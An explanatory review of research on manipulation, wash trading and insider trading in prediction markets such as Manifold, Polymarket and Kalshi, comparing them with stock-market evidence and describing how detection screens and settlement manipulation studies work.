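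The trades planted in experiments are small, and real partisans have more to spend. On October 15, 2004, a single trader sold so many contracts on Bush's re-election on TradeSports, a Dublin exchange, that the price fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf, who obtained the record of every trade, found that five minutes after the selling began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After an earlier drop of 13 points, on September 13, the price took about 45 minutes to recover once the selling stopped.

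Rhode and Strumpf also calculated what the seller would have made or lost by buying the contracts back at once. The October attack would have lost about $2,700 on sales of $21,000. The September one might have made as much as $1,600 on $40,000, because the price recovered slowly enough for the seller to buy back at a discount. If the seller wanted publicity, the October loss hardly mattered, since the *Wall Street Journal* reported the plunge.

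Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers bet on elections in a market centered on Wall Street, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the last weeks of a campaign. In 1916, bettors wagered about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund for betting.

Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations of foul play and found 46. Nineteen alleged outright manipulation of the odds. The other 27 alleged sham bets between friends, or bluffs, in which a bettor offered odds and withdrew the offer when someone accepted. The shams and bluffs had little effect. In presidential races, when newspapers accused Republicans of manipulation, the Democrat's price fell about two cents and recovered the next day. When they accused Democrats, it rose about 12 cents over two days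 and then dropped sharply. With state and city races included, the Democrat's price was still higher five days after an accusation against Democrats than before it, so local races may have been easier to distort.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows which accusations were true and some of the price jumps may have reflected real news. Newspapers were also most likely to allege manipulation just after an unusual jump in the odds, and unusual jumps tend to fade whatever their cause.

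More recent cases raise the same doubt. In 2012, someone apparently tried to prop up one side of the presidential market on Intrade, another online exchange. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every transaction over the market's two years and found that the forecast emerged from the interaction of traders following many different strategies. That makes it hard to say what the price would have been without any one of them. It is also hard to tell a manipulator from a rich optimist, since both keep buying the same contract.

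In 2024, Theo, the French trader with the private polls, bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and pushed up the price for a time. Many people suspected manipulation, but Trump went on to win the election.

Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, someone used a mailing list to urge members of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, to buy the party's contracts. Trading then rose in every party's contracts, so volume alone would not have revealed the campaign. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) counts this as a successful manipulation with a short-lived effect.

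### Trades that were still visible after sixty days

A much larger experiment had less reassuring results. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called Mana. Users could not turn Mana back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar, and they competed for places on a leaderboard. The markets covered topics including politics, wars, sport and the pace of AI development, and had 27 traders each on average.

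The two economists randomly chose whether to push a market's price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. Without interference, the markets they pushed up and the markets they pushed down would have had about the same average price, so any gap beyond chance came from the experiment. The New York and TradeSports records don't allow this comparison.

The gap started at 10 points and narrowed to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after sixty days, so more than half of the push remained. But in the 46 markets that had settled by then, the push had no detectable effect on the price. That supports Macey and Enriques's point that a false price can't outlast settlement, though many contracts settle months or years after they open.

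Manifold's way of setting prices helps to explain this. Its users trade against an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No contracts and calculates a price from the number of each. For a market that opens at 50%, the program keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each. A user who spends about 105 Mana gets 201 Yes contracts, leaving about 905 Yes and 1,105 No in the pool. The price is the No contracts' share of the pool, so it rises to 55%. No other user had to agree to sell, and the price will stay at 55% until someone trades.

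Traders had almost nothing to gain by reversing the push. If the true chance is 50%, the buyer has paid 105 Mana for contracts worth 100, so whoever reverses the push can expect to gain about 5 Mana, or five cents for charity. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move, so in markets priced near 50%, the reward for correcting the price was never more than about ten cents.

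The same arithmetic gives a reward of about $6 for a typical round on the Iowa market's winner contract, where prices recovered within hours. On TradeSports, buyers gained the $2,700 that the October seller lost, and prices recovered within minutes. These markets differ in many other ways, but traders who could earn thousands of dollars were, unsurprisingly, quicker than traders who could earn a dime.

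Pushes still distorted prices when real money was at stake. In late 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, less a fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, pushing prices by four points and spending an average of $15.72 on each push. Prices again recovered partly and were still distorted on every recorded day until the site closed these markets in February 2025. The recovery seemed somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but among markets where someone had traded in the previous 24 hours, real-money prices recovered 43% of the push and play-money prices 51%.

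### Why some prices recover and others do not

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the partial recovery with a model in which traders disagree about the odds and dislike risk. After a push, each trader sells a little, or buys a little of the other side, but together they don't bet enough to bring the price all the way back. In a simulation with eleven traders, the price recovers about 40% of the push and then stops moving. With more traders, the price recovers faster and further because they have more money between them.

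The outcome also depends on where traders get their opinions. Moving the price is very hard if they already agree on the true odds. But if they adopt the market price as their own estimate, the price never recovers, because the manipulation has changed their estimates too.

The Manifold results fit this reasonably well. Prices recovered 33% of the push within a week in markets with an above-average number of traders, and 17% in the rest. They recovered 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders. Outside information also seemed to help. Prices recovered 47% within a week when the same question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that users could consult, compared with 23% elsewhere. Only about 9% of the markets had a matching question on Metaculus, so that difference could be due to chance. Markets with more traders may also differ from the others in ways that nobody measured.

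The size of the push may matter as well. Traders on TradeSports treated a fall from 54 to 10 with no news as absurd, but a move from 50 to 55 looks like somebody's opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a moderate push lasts longest, because a tiny one can't achieve much and a huge one isn't believable, but their own pushes were nearly all the same size. They also made only one trade in each market. A determined manipulator would trade repeatedly, so their figures may understate the danger.

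None of this shows what would happen with tens of millions of dollars. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Bridget Smart and colleagues, approaches that question by simulating 100 traders who bet on an election. At each step, every trader receives a noisy signal of the true odds, places a bet that suits their budget and appetite for risk, and revises their opinion. The simulation then adds a "whale", a trader with a large budget who always believes the contract is worth 60 cents, about ten cents too much. To cause a meaningful error in the price, the whale needs roughly 40% of all the money in the market, or about 67 times the average of the other traders.

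This threshold is less solid than it sounds. Smart and colleagues also solve a simplified version of the model algebraically, and its formula has no point at which manipulation starts to work. The error in the price equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the whale's own error. A whale with 30% of the money who overvalues the contract by ten cents makes the price three cents too high, and one with 10% makes it one cent too high. Small distortions were easy to miss in the simulation because, even without a whale, the price was typically between 7 and 30 cents away from the truth, depending on the settings. The simulated traders also get fresh information about the true odds at every step, as if they could all look at Metaculus, which gives the model a strong tendency to recover.

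Traders who cling to old opinions slow the price's recovery. Copying the market price in moderation does little harm, but when traders rely on it completely, the price swings back and forth and takes longer to settle. Well-informed traders profit from the whale's presence, as Macey and Enriques would expect.

It is unclear whether bigger markets are safer from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest they may not be, at least against a price move of a given size. Moving a large market by four points is expensive, and so is moving it back, and people with limited savings may not want to bet that much against a stranger. An expensive trade is also more likely to look like the work of someone who knows something. On the other hand, a large market attracts well-funded professionals, who can earn far more than ten cents by correcting the price. The TradeSports episodes favor the second view, but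 they involved tens of thousands of dollars. In the simulation, a manipulator's success depends on their share of the money in the market, which would make a big contract on a presidential election hard to distort for long and an obscure contract on the same exchange easy.

### Misleading the onlookers

Most of these studies track the price but not the people who act on it before it recovers. Laboratory experiments can include those people, because the researcher knows the right answer and can pay some participants to hide it from others.

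The first of these experiments had no onlookers and tested only the effect on the price. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) had participants trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount that it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that grew with the median price. Everyone knew which way these traders wanted the price to go, which matches the condition in Hanson and Oprea's model that traders have a fair idea of the manipulator's aims. The traders with the bonus bid higher, as expected, but the others allowed for it, and the price remained as informative as it was without the bonus.

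*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* added people who watched the trading and guessed whether the asset would be worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times out of three. The manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value unrelated to the true one. They tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. However, these manipulators paid for their own trading losses, and several had the same target, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others.

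Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. In their experiment, eight traders each started a round with money worth $1.50 and a private clue about whether an event would be "Black" or "White". The clues were again right two times out of three. If five clues pointed to Black and three to White, together they implied an 80% chance of Black. Sixteen of the 20 rounds in the manipulation session also included a manipulator. The manipulator knew the answer, had plenty of cash, and was paid only when onlookers bet on the wrong outcome, with no deduction for trading losses.

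In this case, forecasters watching the market divided 100 units of money between the two outcomes and could change the split as they watched. There was a one-in-five chance that their decision would freeze at a random moment in the last two minutes of a round, so they couldn't safely wait for the price to recover. Under these conditions, the manipulators misled the forecasters.

The manipulators mostly distorted trade prices, though. Unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, so a newspaper that quoted these offers rather than the latest trade might be harder to fool.

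The experiment deliberately gave the manipulators every advantage. Each version ran only once, with one group of traders, and another group might have resisted better. Still, the experiment shows that the reassuring results of earlier lab studies depended partly on manipulators who cared about losing money. A foreign government or a billionaire with a favorite candidate might not care.

### Racehorses and shares

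The stock market has nothing like Manifold, where a researcher can nudge prices in hundreds of small markets for a dollar or two each. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer used the racetrack as a substitute. He placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes of the bets, and the final odds were almost the same as those of similar horses he had not bet on.

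The odds recovered faster than on Manifold for several reasons. Races happen every day, so regular bettors probably had similar ideas about what a horse's odds should be. The market closed within the hour. Camerer also withdrew his bets, so the odds would have stayed wrong only if other bettors had followed him. On Manifold and in Iowa, the experimenters' bets mostly stayed in the market, so other traders had to outbid them.

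Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010) ran a laboratory experiment closer to stock manipulation. They added a computer program to an asset market, and the program always bought early and sold late, whatever the price. Average prices rose when the asset was worth little and some of the human traders knew it. In other cases the program made little difference, and it had no significant effect on the last price of the session, which is the price that someone marking the close tries to move. According to Deck and colleagues, the program made a profit, while the human traders lost money whether they were informed or not.

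The profit is the important difference from the event-market experiments. A stock manipulator, unlike the wealthy supporter, is usually trying to make money from the trades themselves. Rhode and Strumpf explain that a 1992 model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale shows how this can work without any false statements. Other investors see someone buying, think the buyer may know something, and buy too, and the manipulator sells to them. Traders who learn from the price make the manipulator's profit possible, and they are also why a push on Manifold can last.

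Researchers have found this kind of manipulation in real stock markets, including the trading pools of the 1920s, penny stock promotions, and brokers' trading on their own account. These studies start from what manipulators actually did, so, like the New York newspapers, they can't show what the price would otherwise have been or give a recovery time to compare with Manifold's sixty days.

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the manipulation of a real stock either. An experimental asset pays out at the end of the session, so anyone who buys at too high a price finds out almost at once. This makes the asset resemble an event contract, even when the experiment is about shares. Someone who bets against a real penny stock has no settlement date to wait for.

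## Transaction records: how much suspicious trading there is

The experiments show how prices respond when somebody interferes with them, but not how often this happens, and they reveal little about insiders. Outsiders can try to count suspicious trades on Polymarket's international market because its blockchain records every trade and the wallets on both sides. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) covers all of these trades up to September 2026, about 1.24 billion by 3.17 million accounts. On Kalshi, outsiders can see the trades but not who made them.

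Researchers have found a lot of fake trading in Polymarket's transaction records. Their counts of suspected insider trading range from 967 accounts to more than 200,000 bets, and much of the difference comes from how they defined suspicious trading.

### Trading with oneself

A wash trader needs only two wallets and some money to pass between them. In November 2024, two Polymarket wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 sold the same 7,291 No contracts back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. The contracts cost 98.3 cents each, so roughly $7,200 produced about 656,000 contracts of volume. The trading stopped when someone else's order came between theirs. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) found 200 wallets whose names began with MAY. Together, these wallets traded more than 116 million contracts, almost entirely with one another, and lost $57.86.

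Other wash traders use more complex patterns. One batch of 95 contracts went through 985 trades among 16 wallets before it returned to the open market. In a triangular trade, two wallets buy opposite sides, one of them sells to a third wallet, and the third closes out against the one that didn't sell. Every wallet ends with no position, but no pair has traded twice, so a search for simple back-and-forth trading would miss it.

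Sirolly and colleagues look for a more general sign of wash trading, which is that traders keep closing their positions and deal mostly with others who do the same. Each wallet starts with a score from 0 to 1, equal to the share of its trading in markets where it closed its position. A program then repeatedly averages each wallet's starting score with the current scores of its trading partners, giving more weight to partners with whom the wallet traded more, until the scores stop changing.

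Two wash wallets that start with a score of 1 and trade only with each other stay at 1. An honest market maker that always closes its positions also starts at 1. If its customers start at 0.2 and trade only with it, its score settles at about 0.73 and theirs at about 0.47. The program counts a trade as a likely wash trade only if both sides score highly, so it should not flag the market maker's ordinary trades.

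By this method, nearly a quarter of Polymarket's volume between November 2022 and October 2025 was probably wash trading, and 14% of its wallets probably took part. The wash-trading share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose to about 20% by early October 2025. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports contracts and 3% in cryptocurrency contracts.

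Traders had reason to fake volume because it cost almost nothing and seemed likely to earn a reward. Polymarket charged no trading fee at the time and did not check identities, so anyone could open thousands of wallets. Many users expected it to issue a crypto token and give it away to active traders (an airdrop), and in October 2025 the company confirmed that it would. The home page also ranked contracts by their volume over the previous day, so a burst of fake trades could make a contract more prominent. The cheapest method was to trade contracts priced below a cent, because each counted as a full contract of volume. Such trading rose sharply from January 2024.

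Nobody has a list of proven wash traders to check the estimate against, but Sirolly and colleagues found supporting evidence that their program had not used, such as wallets that sent each other money directly. Some of their clusters contain tens of thousands of wallets. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) uses a much narrower test that catches only wallets that trade with themselves or pairs that reverse their trade within about four minutes. Its median for 600 markets is 0.97%, described as a lower bound because the test would miss trades that pass through triangles or long chains of wallets. Fan and colleagues used the network method on the markets they studied and flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded. The true figure for Polymarket as a whole is probably well above 1%, but the estimate of a quarter depends on one method and on a period when people were hoping for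 free tokens.

Wash trading is most likely to mislead people who take high volume as a sign that a price is trustworthy. Wash traders typically lost a little money overall because outsiders sometimes intercepted their orders at prices that favored the outsiders.

### Accounts that behave like insiders

The lowest estimate of insider trading comes from *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung. It covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. The researchers mainly wanted to know who makes the prices accurate, so they had to separate skill from luck.

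*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test for skilled trading. For each account, a computer keeps the events, amounts, prices and times of the real trades but randomly chooses, for each event, whether the account bought or sold. It does this 10,000 times and calculates the profit each time. An account counts as skilled if its real profit beats 95% of the random versions. About 3% of accounts passed, and 44% of those passed again on a separate set of events. The equivalent figure for mutual-fund managers is around 10%.

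Large winnings were a poor guide to skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark. Macey and Enriques report that the skilled accounts traded in 78 markets on average, and they attribute those accounts' edge to quick and careful use of public information.

The skill test can't find most insiders, because it covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events, and a typical insider has inside information about only one, such as a soldier who knows about a raid or a film editor who knows an ending. Randomizing the direction of a single bet gives only two possible results, so the test couldn't distinguish even a perfect bet from a lucky guess.

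The researchers therefore built a separate screen for insiders. The April 2026 version flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before an event, traded in nothing else, met minimums for bet size and profit, and went quiet afterward. Macey and Enriques summarize the revised June version, which looks for implausibly good records in markets where insiders are likely, suspicious timing, and continued buying regardless of price. It identifies 967 accounts, or about one in 1,800. They made 0.2% of trades by volume and 1.3% of profits, and appear in 6% of markets.

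Macey and Enriques conclude that insider trading on Polymarket is "localized and sporadic rather than pervasive." Fake volume doesn't affect this conclusion much, since if a quarter of the volume was fake, the insiders' share of genuine trading would rise from 0.2% to just under 0.3%. A more serious problem is that the count fell by half in two months, presumably because the criteria changed, since both versions cover the same 1.72 million accounts.

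Nobody has tested the screen against a list of known insiders, so its error rate is unknown. It is encouraging that the April version flagged three accounts that had bet on Maduro's fall, and that the profit of the largest matches the figure in the soldier's indictment to the dollar. But that account was conspicuous enough that members of the public noticed it without a screen.

The flagged accounts may have affected prices more than their small share of volume suggests. crypto.news reports that the 1,950 accounts in the April version moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. The flagged accounts traded in too few events to explain why Polymarket's prices are accurate overall.

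### A much wider screen

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) examined more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in every market it traded, because an insider may know about one event and guess at others. A wallet scored higher in a market if its bets were large compared with other people's or with its own usual bets, if they were profitable, if they came shortly before the event, and if they all went in one direction.

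Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. About 70% of the settled pairs made money, and the total profit was $143.0 million. In their first summary, they called this almost certainly a lower bound, because they had left out positions under $500 and anyone who deliberately kept their bets small.

A trader can win 70% of the time without special knowledge. Someone who buys only contracts priced at 90 cents, for example, will win about nine times in ten. The relevant test is whether the flagged wallets won more often than the prices they paid implied. Macey and Enriques, citing the revised paper, report that these wallets were on the winning side in 75.03% of 197,705 settled cases, compared with the 74.35% implied by their prices. The difference, 0.69 points before rounding, comes to about 1,360 extra wins.

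The dollar figures are harder to dismiss. The flagged wallets earned about $119 million more than the prices of their trades implied, because the large bets did much better than the small ones. Mitts and Ofir divided the cases into four tiers by score. The top two tiers earned $171.8 million more than prices implied, and the bottom two earned $52.8 million less.

Some of that pattern would appear even if nobody had inside information, because large bets that make money score higher. A gambler who bet $200,000 on a hunch would score near the top if the bet won and lower if it lost. It is unclear how much of the $171.8 million comes from this effect.

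The revised paper no longer presents the $143 million as a measure of insider-trading profits, or as a minimum for them. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts describes the method as "just a statistical screen." His examples of informed traders include someone who bet on a strike on Iran 70 minutes before the news broke, but also people who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election, which is the kind of research that prediction markets are supposed to reward.

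The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), which favors banning the contracts most exposed to insiders, avoided the problem of expensive favorites by studying only longshots. ACDC defines a longshot as at least $2,500 bet within an hour on an outcome priced at 35% or less, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*. If prices were right, such bets would win at most 35% of the time. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 66,425 longshots and reports that 52% of those on military and defense contracts won.

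This result is striking because ACDC did not choose these bets for having won. However, many of them may have been on the same few events. If a hundred people bet on a strike and it happens, their wins are closer to one surprising result than to a hundred.

ACDC then looked for the most likely insiders, whom it calls Orcas. These are traders who bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75% of their longshots. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* counts 152 of them in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million. More than half placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. Their average win rate was 97.2%, partly because the definition excludes anyone below 75%. ACDC accepts that some of them may have been lucky.

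### How often a flag is right

Insiders are rare, which is a problem for all of these screens. Suppose the 967 accounts really were all the insiders among 1.72 million accounts, and a screen caught 90% of insiders and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would catch about 870 insiders but also flag about 17,190 innocent accounts, so only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag no more than one innocent account in 2,000. If insiders were ten times as common as the study suggests, the share of correct flags from the original screen would also rise, to about one in three.

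An exchange could also narrow the search to markets where insiders are more common. If one trader in a hundred on contracts about military raids is an insider, nearly half the traders the same screen flags there are insiders. For a similar reason, *ForesightFlow* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring Polymarket trades in real time, concentrates on the kinds of market where informed trading is most likely.

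Another option is to add a second test. If it had the same accuracy as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both tests would flag 783 insiders and 172 innocent accounts, so more than four in five of the accounts flagged twice would be insiders. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related. Someone who opens an account on impulse to bet $5,000 on one dramatic event looks suspicious in several ways at once, because the account is new, the bet is large for that person, and all the money is on one side.

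A stricter screen also misses more insiders. It is most likely to miss people who have used Polymarket for years and bet on their secret from an old account full of football bets, because the account isn't new and one good result among hundreds won't make them look skilled. Someone who stakes $400, or splits a larger bet into stakes that small across several wallets, falls below Mitts and Ofir's $500 cutoff. Macey and Enriques note that Mitts and Ofir warn against treating an estimate like 967 as a ceiling, because the method may overlook people who have inside information only once.

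The figure of 967 could be too high, because it includes lucky gamblers, or too low, because the screens were unlikely to find insiders who took even modest precautions.

### Looking for leaks in the price

Researchers can look for prices that moved before the relevant news was public, rather than for suspicious accounts. *ForesightFlow* proposes an Information Leakage Score, which divides the price change before the news by the total change from the contract's first price to its settlement. If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and pays $1, then 40 cents of the 80-cent rise came before the news, and the score is 0.5. The score does not identify anyone, and an early rise could come from good research as easily as from a leak.

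In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) could calculate the score for only 88 of 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, regulatory and corporate events. Only 12 of those scores held up when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news. Of 32 markets linked to publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading, only one produced a score. That market, on US approval of a Bitcoin fund, scored 0.012, which means that almost none of the price change came before the news.

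Many of the documented cases involved contracts with vague terms such as "strike" or "custody", which make it hard to determine when the event became public. Deadlines cause another problem. Suppose a contract on an event happening before the end of the year opens at 50 cents and drifts down to 15 cents by late December because nothing has happened. An insider then pushes the price up to 20 cents, and the event takes place the next day. The score is −0.6 because the price was still 30 cents lower than at the start, even though the last rise was a leak.

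The score can even change sign depending on the date chosen. For a contract on a strike on Iran by April 30, Nechepurenko got a score of 0.113 when measuring up to the event and −0.331 when measuring up to settlement. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) also reports that the public index of Polymarket trades had no wallet-level trades for this contract from before settlement, so the index could not be used to check who had moved the price.

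Fan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by analyzing several contracts together. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thus expected a strike that year but saw only about a 27% chance that, if it came that year, it would come by February 28.

A trader who bought the February contract at that price made 80 cents. Fan and colleagues attribute about 7 cents of that profit to being right that a strike would happen and 73 cents to being right about the date. An analyst who follows the news might regularly earn the 7 cents, but an officer with access to the plans would know the date. Across 338 groups of geopolitical contracts like these, a small number of large accounts made most of the profit from being right about dates.

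This looks like what insiders would do, but once Fan and colleagues accounted for the current price, these accounts' trades did not help predict whether an event was only days away. Prices also anticipated surprises poorly. A day before the first public report, they pointed the right way for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study. The 56% should be higher if people with advance knowledge often traded enough to move prices. Many of them may still have traded, but too cautiously to have much effect.

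Some evidence also comes from Kalshi, a registered exchange. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett 2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades there to see how far each one moved the price and how much of the movement lasted. A lasting movement is a standard sign that the trader knew something. Informed trades had a greater effect in contracts tied to a single name than in broad-based ones, as one would expect if a few people know the answer in advance.

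Even so, Bartlett finds that market makers charged only modestly wider spreads on single-name contracts and earned twice as much per contract. Ordinary customers bet too much on Yes in markets that usually settle at No, and their losses more than covered what the market makers lost to informed traders. Insider trading on Kalshi may therefore have little visible effect on its spreads.

### Insider trading before mergers and earnings

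No public ledger lists every share trader's account, so much of economists' evidence comes from prosecutions. The best-known study is Lisa Meulbroek's 1992 study of insiders caught by the authorities. According to Macey and Enriques's account of it, about half of the rise in a target company's share price before a merger announcement came on days when insiders were trading.

That figure may not apply to insiders in general. Patel and Putniņš (2021) find in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* that authorities are more likely to detect insider trading when the price or volume jumps before the announcement. Insiders who have been caught will therefore seem to move prices even if most insiders do not.

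Patel and Putniņš try to estimate how much insider trading is never caught. They collected 453 prosecuted cases involving US company news between 1996 and 2016, 365 about mergers and 88 about quarterly earnings. A case appears in their data only if somebody traded illegally and the authorities found out, so they estimate the two probabilities together. Some factors, such as the number of financial advisers who know about a deal, make insider trading more likely, while others, such as a larger SEC budget, make it easier to catch. They infer how much went undetected by comparing how prosecutions vary with each kind of factor.

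One study concludes that insiders traded before about one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements. It estimates that there was at least four times as much insider trading as prosecutors brought to court, and puts the chance of detection and prosecution at about 15%. For trading on earnings, that chance rose to as much as 30% by 2016. The study also finds that insider trading became less common after the SEC began paying whistleblowers in 2010.

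Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam used a different method and got a similar estimate for mergers. They looked for unusual trading in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, in the 30 days before a merger announcement. PBS's *Study* (2014) reports that up to 25% of mergers from 1996 to 2012 may have involved insider trading, with an average profit of $1.6 million. Patel and Putniņš caution that this method could count people trading on rumors as insiders, and that it misses insiders who bought shares instead.

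Macey and Enriques use these estimates to argue that insider trading is common in shares and rare in event markets, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because the estimates measure different things. Patel and Putniņš count announcements before which at least one insider traded. The closest figure for Polymarket is the 6% of markets with a suspected insider, not the one account in 1,800 or the 0.2% of volume. Insider trading in the stock market would also look tiny as a percentage of all investors or of all shares traded.

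Even the 6% isn't fairly comparable with the rate for mergers. Somebody always knows about a merger in advance, but many Polymarket contracts are on things nobody knows in advance, such as next week's weather or Friday's Bitcoin price. In Nechepurenko's data, about 15% of the markets are on military, regulatory or corporate events, where secrets are most likely. If all the suspected insiders traded in markets like these, they would be present in around 40% of them, twice the rate for mergers. This is a rough calculation from two different samples, and some of the suspects probably bet on sports, so the true proportion may be much lower. Still, the calculation shows how much the rate depends on which contracts are counted.

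The estimates also differ in how they account for undetected cases. Patel and Putniņš start from cases in which the authorities alleged an offense and add an estimate of those that escaped detection. Gómez-Cram and colleagues start from trades that look strange and make no allowance for insiders whose trades looked normal. Nobody can yet apply the stock-market method to event contracts, because it would take hundreds of prosecutions and the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market came in April 2026.

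### An edge is not an offense

None of this research can distinguish trading on leaked information from trading on expertise. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a researcher who worked on *Prediction Market Accuracy* describes a separate study of contracts on companies' earnings. The day before the announcement, the contracts forecast 78% of outcomes correctly, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Employees leaking the figures could have produced that gap, but so could traders who had better models or who corrected for analysts' habit of guessing too low.

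Nechepurenko makes the same point about the skill test, which would give the same result for a wallet that had found a weakness in basketball contracts as for one whose owner read classified cables. Looking at which contracts a wallet traded would help only to a limited extent. In the days before Taylor Swift announced her engagement, a Polymarket user called romanticpaul bought heavily into contracts on it. The user may have heard from a friend of the couple or been a fan who was good at reading the signs. Even if a friend passed on the news, it is far from clear that anyone broke a legal duty, and no screen of trades could settle that question.

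## Observed harm outside the market: settlement prices, news and the events themselves

In several cases from 2026, cheating on event contracts harmed some people who had never bought one. Traders appear to have moved the price of Bitcoin and paid for fake plays of a song to make contracts pay, and some of them threatened a war reporter. The sums were small by stock-market standards. Macey and Enriques call an event contract a side bet, but that implies that cheating on one harms only the people who traded it.

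### Pushing the price that settles a contract

Polymarket sells a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, each of these prices was a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader who held the contract and could move Bitcoin's price slightly at the right second could therefore decide the outcome.

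Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi explained in 1992 how traders can manipulate futures that settle in cash. The seller of such a future pays any rise in the market price above the agreed price and delivers no goods, so nobody can squeeze sellers by cornering the goods. But a trader can buy futures first and then buy the underlying asset to raise the price on which they settle. Suppose a trader holds futures on a million shares and buys 200,000 shares at the close, which raises the price by 10 cents. The futures pay an extra $100,000, at the expense of other futures traders. The trader has overpaid for the shares by about 5 cents each on average and will lose about as much again when selling them, so the manipulation costs around $20,000.

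An event contract pays everything or nothing, so manipulating the underlying price helps only if it moves that price across the contract's threshold. In a five-minute Bitcoin contract, the threshold is the starting price, and Bitcoin usually ends close to it. Half of the windows ended with Bitcoin within 0.066% of its starting price, or $66 on a price of $100,000.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, tests its model on this contract by comparing trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before Polymarket offered any such contracts and after it launched the five-minute one on February 12, 2026. After the launch, one-sided trading in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The rise was nearly four times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract was still close to even odds. In those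 windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, as expected if the buyer had no news.

The researchers then treated the tenth of windows with the largest final bursts as manipulated. These 1,613 windows had bursts at least 16 times the typical flow and fell disproportionately on weekends and overnight, when moving Bitcoin's price costs least. When the burst went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

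The 34% is weaker evidence of manipulation than it appears, because any large late order can overturn a near-certain result, even if the trader is reacting to real news. The launch date, the concentration in close windows and the quick reversal are better evidence that somebody was trying to influence the contract's result.

Hedging, a more innocent explanation, fits the evidence poorly. A market maker who has sold contracts on a rise in Bitcoin might buy some Bitcoin as protection, but market makers' exposure built up steadily through the window, while the buying came almost entirely in the last ten seconds. Market makers also have little to hedge once the result is nearly certain, and bursts overturned many such results.

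### Who took the money

Binance doesn't publish its customers' identities, so the researchers used trading profits to look for the manipulators on Polymarket. They flagged 821 of about 243,000 wallets, each of which had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 from them overall. In less than two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated windows, and everyone else, mostly retail customers, lost $7.6 million.

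These figures are probably too high. Among 243,000 gamblers, some will pass the $2,000 test by luck, and lucky gamblers would also roughly break even elsewhere. Grouping the big winners together inflates their profits and everybody else's losses. The market makers' results are harder to attribute to luck, because the researchers identified them mainly by how they traded. The market makers earned an average of $215 in a normal window and lost an average of $381 in a manipulated one.

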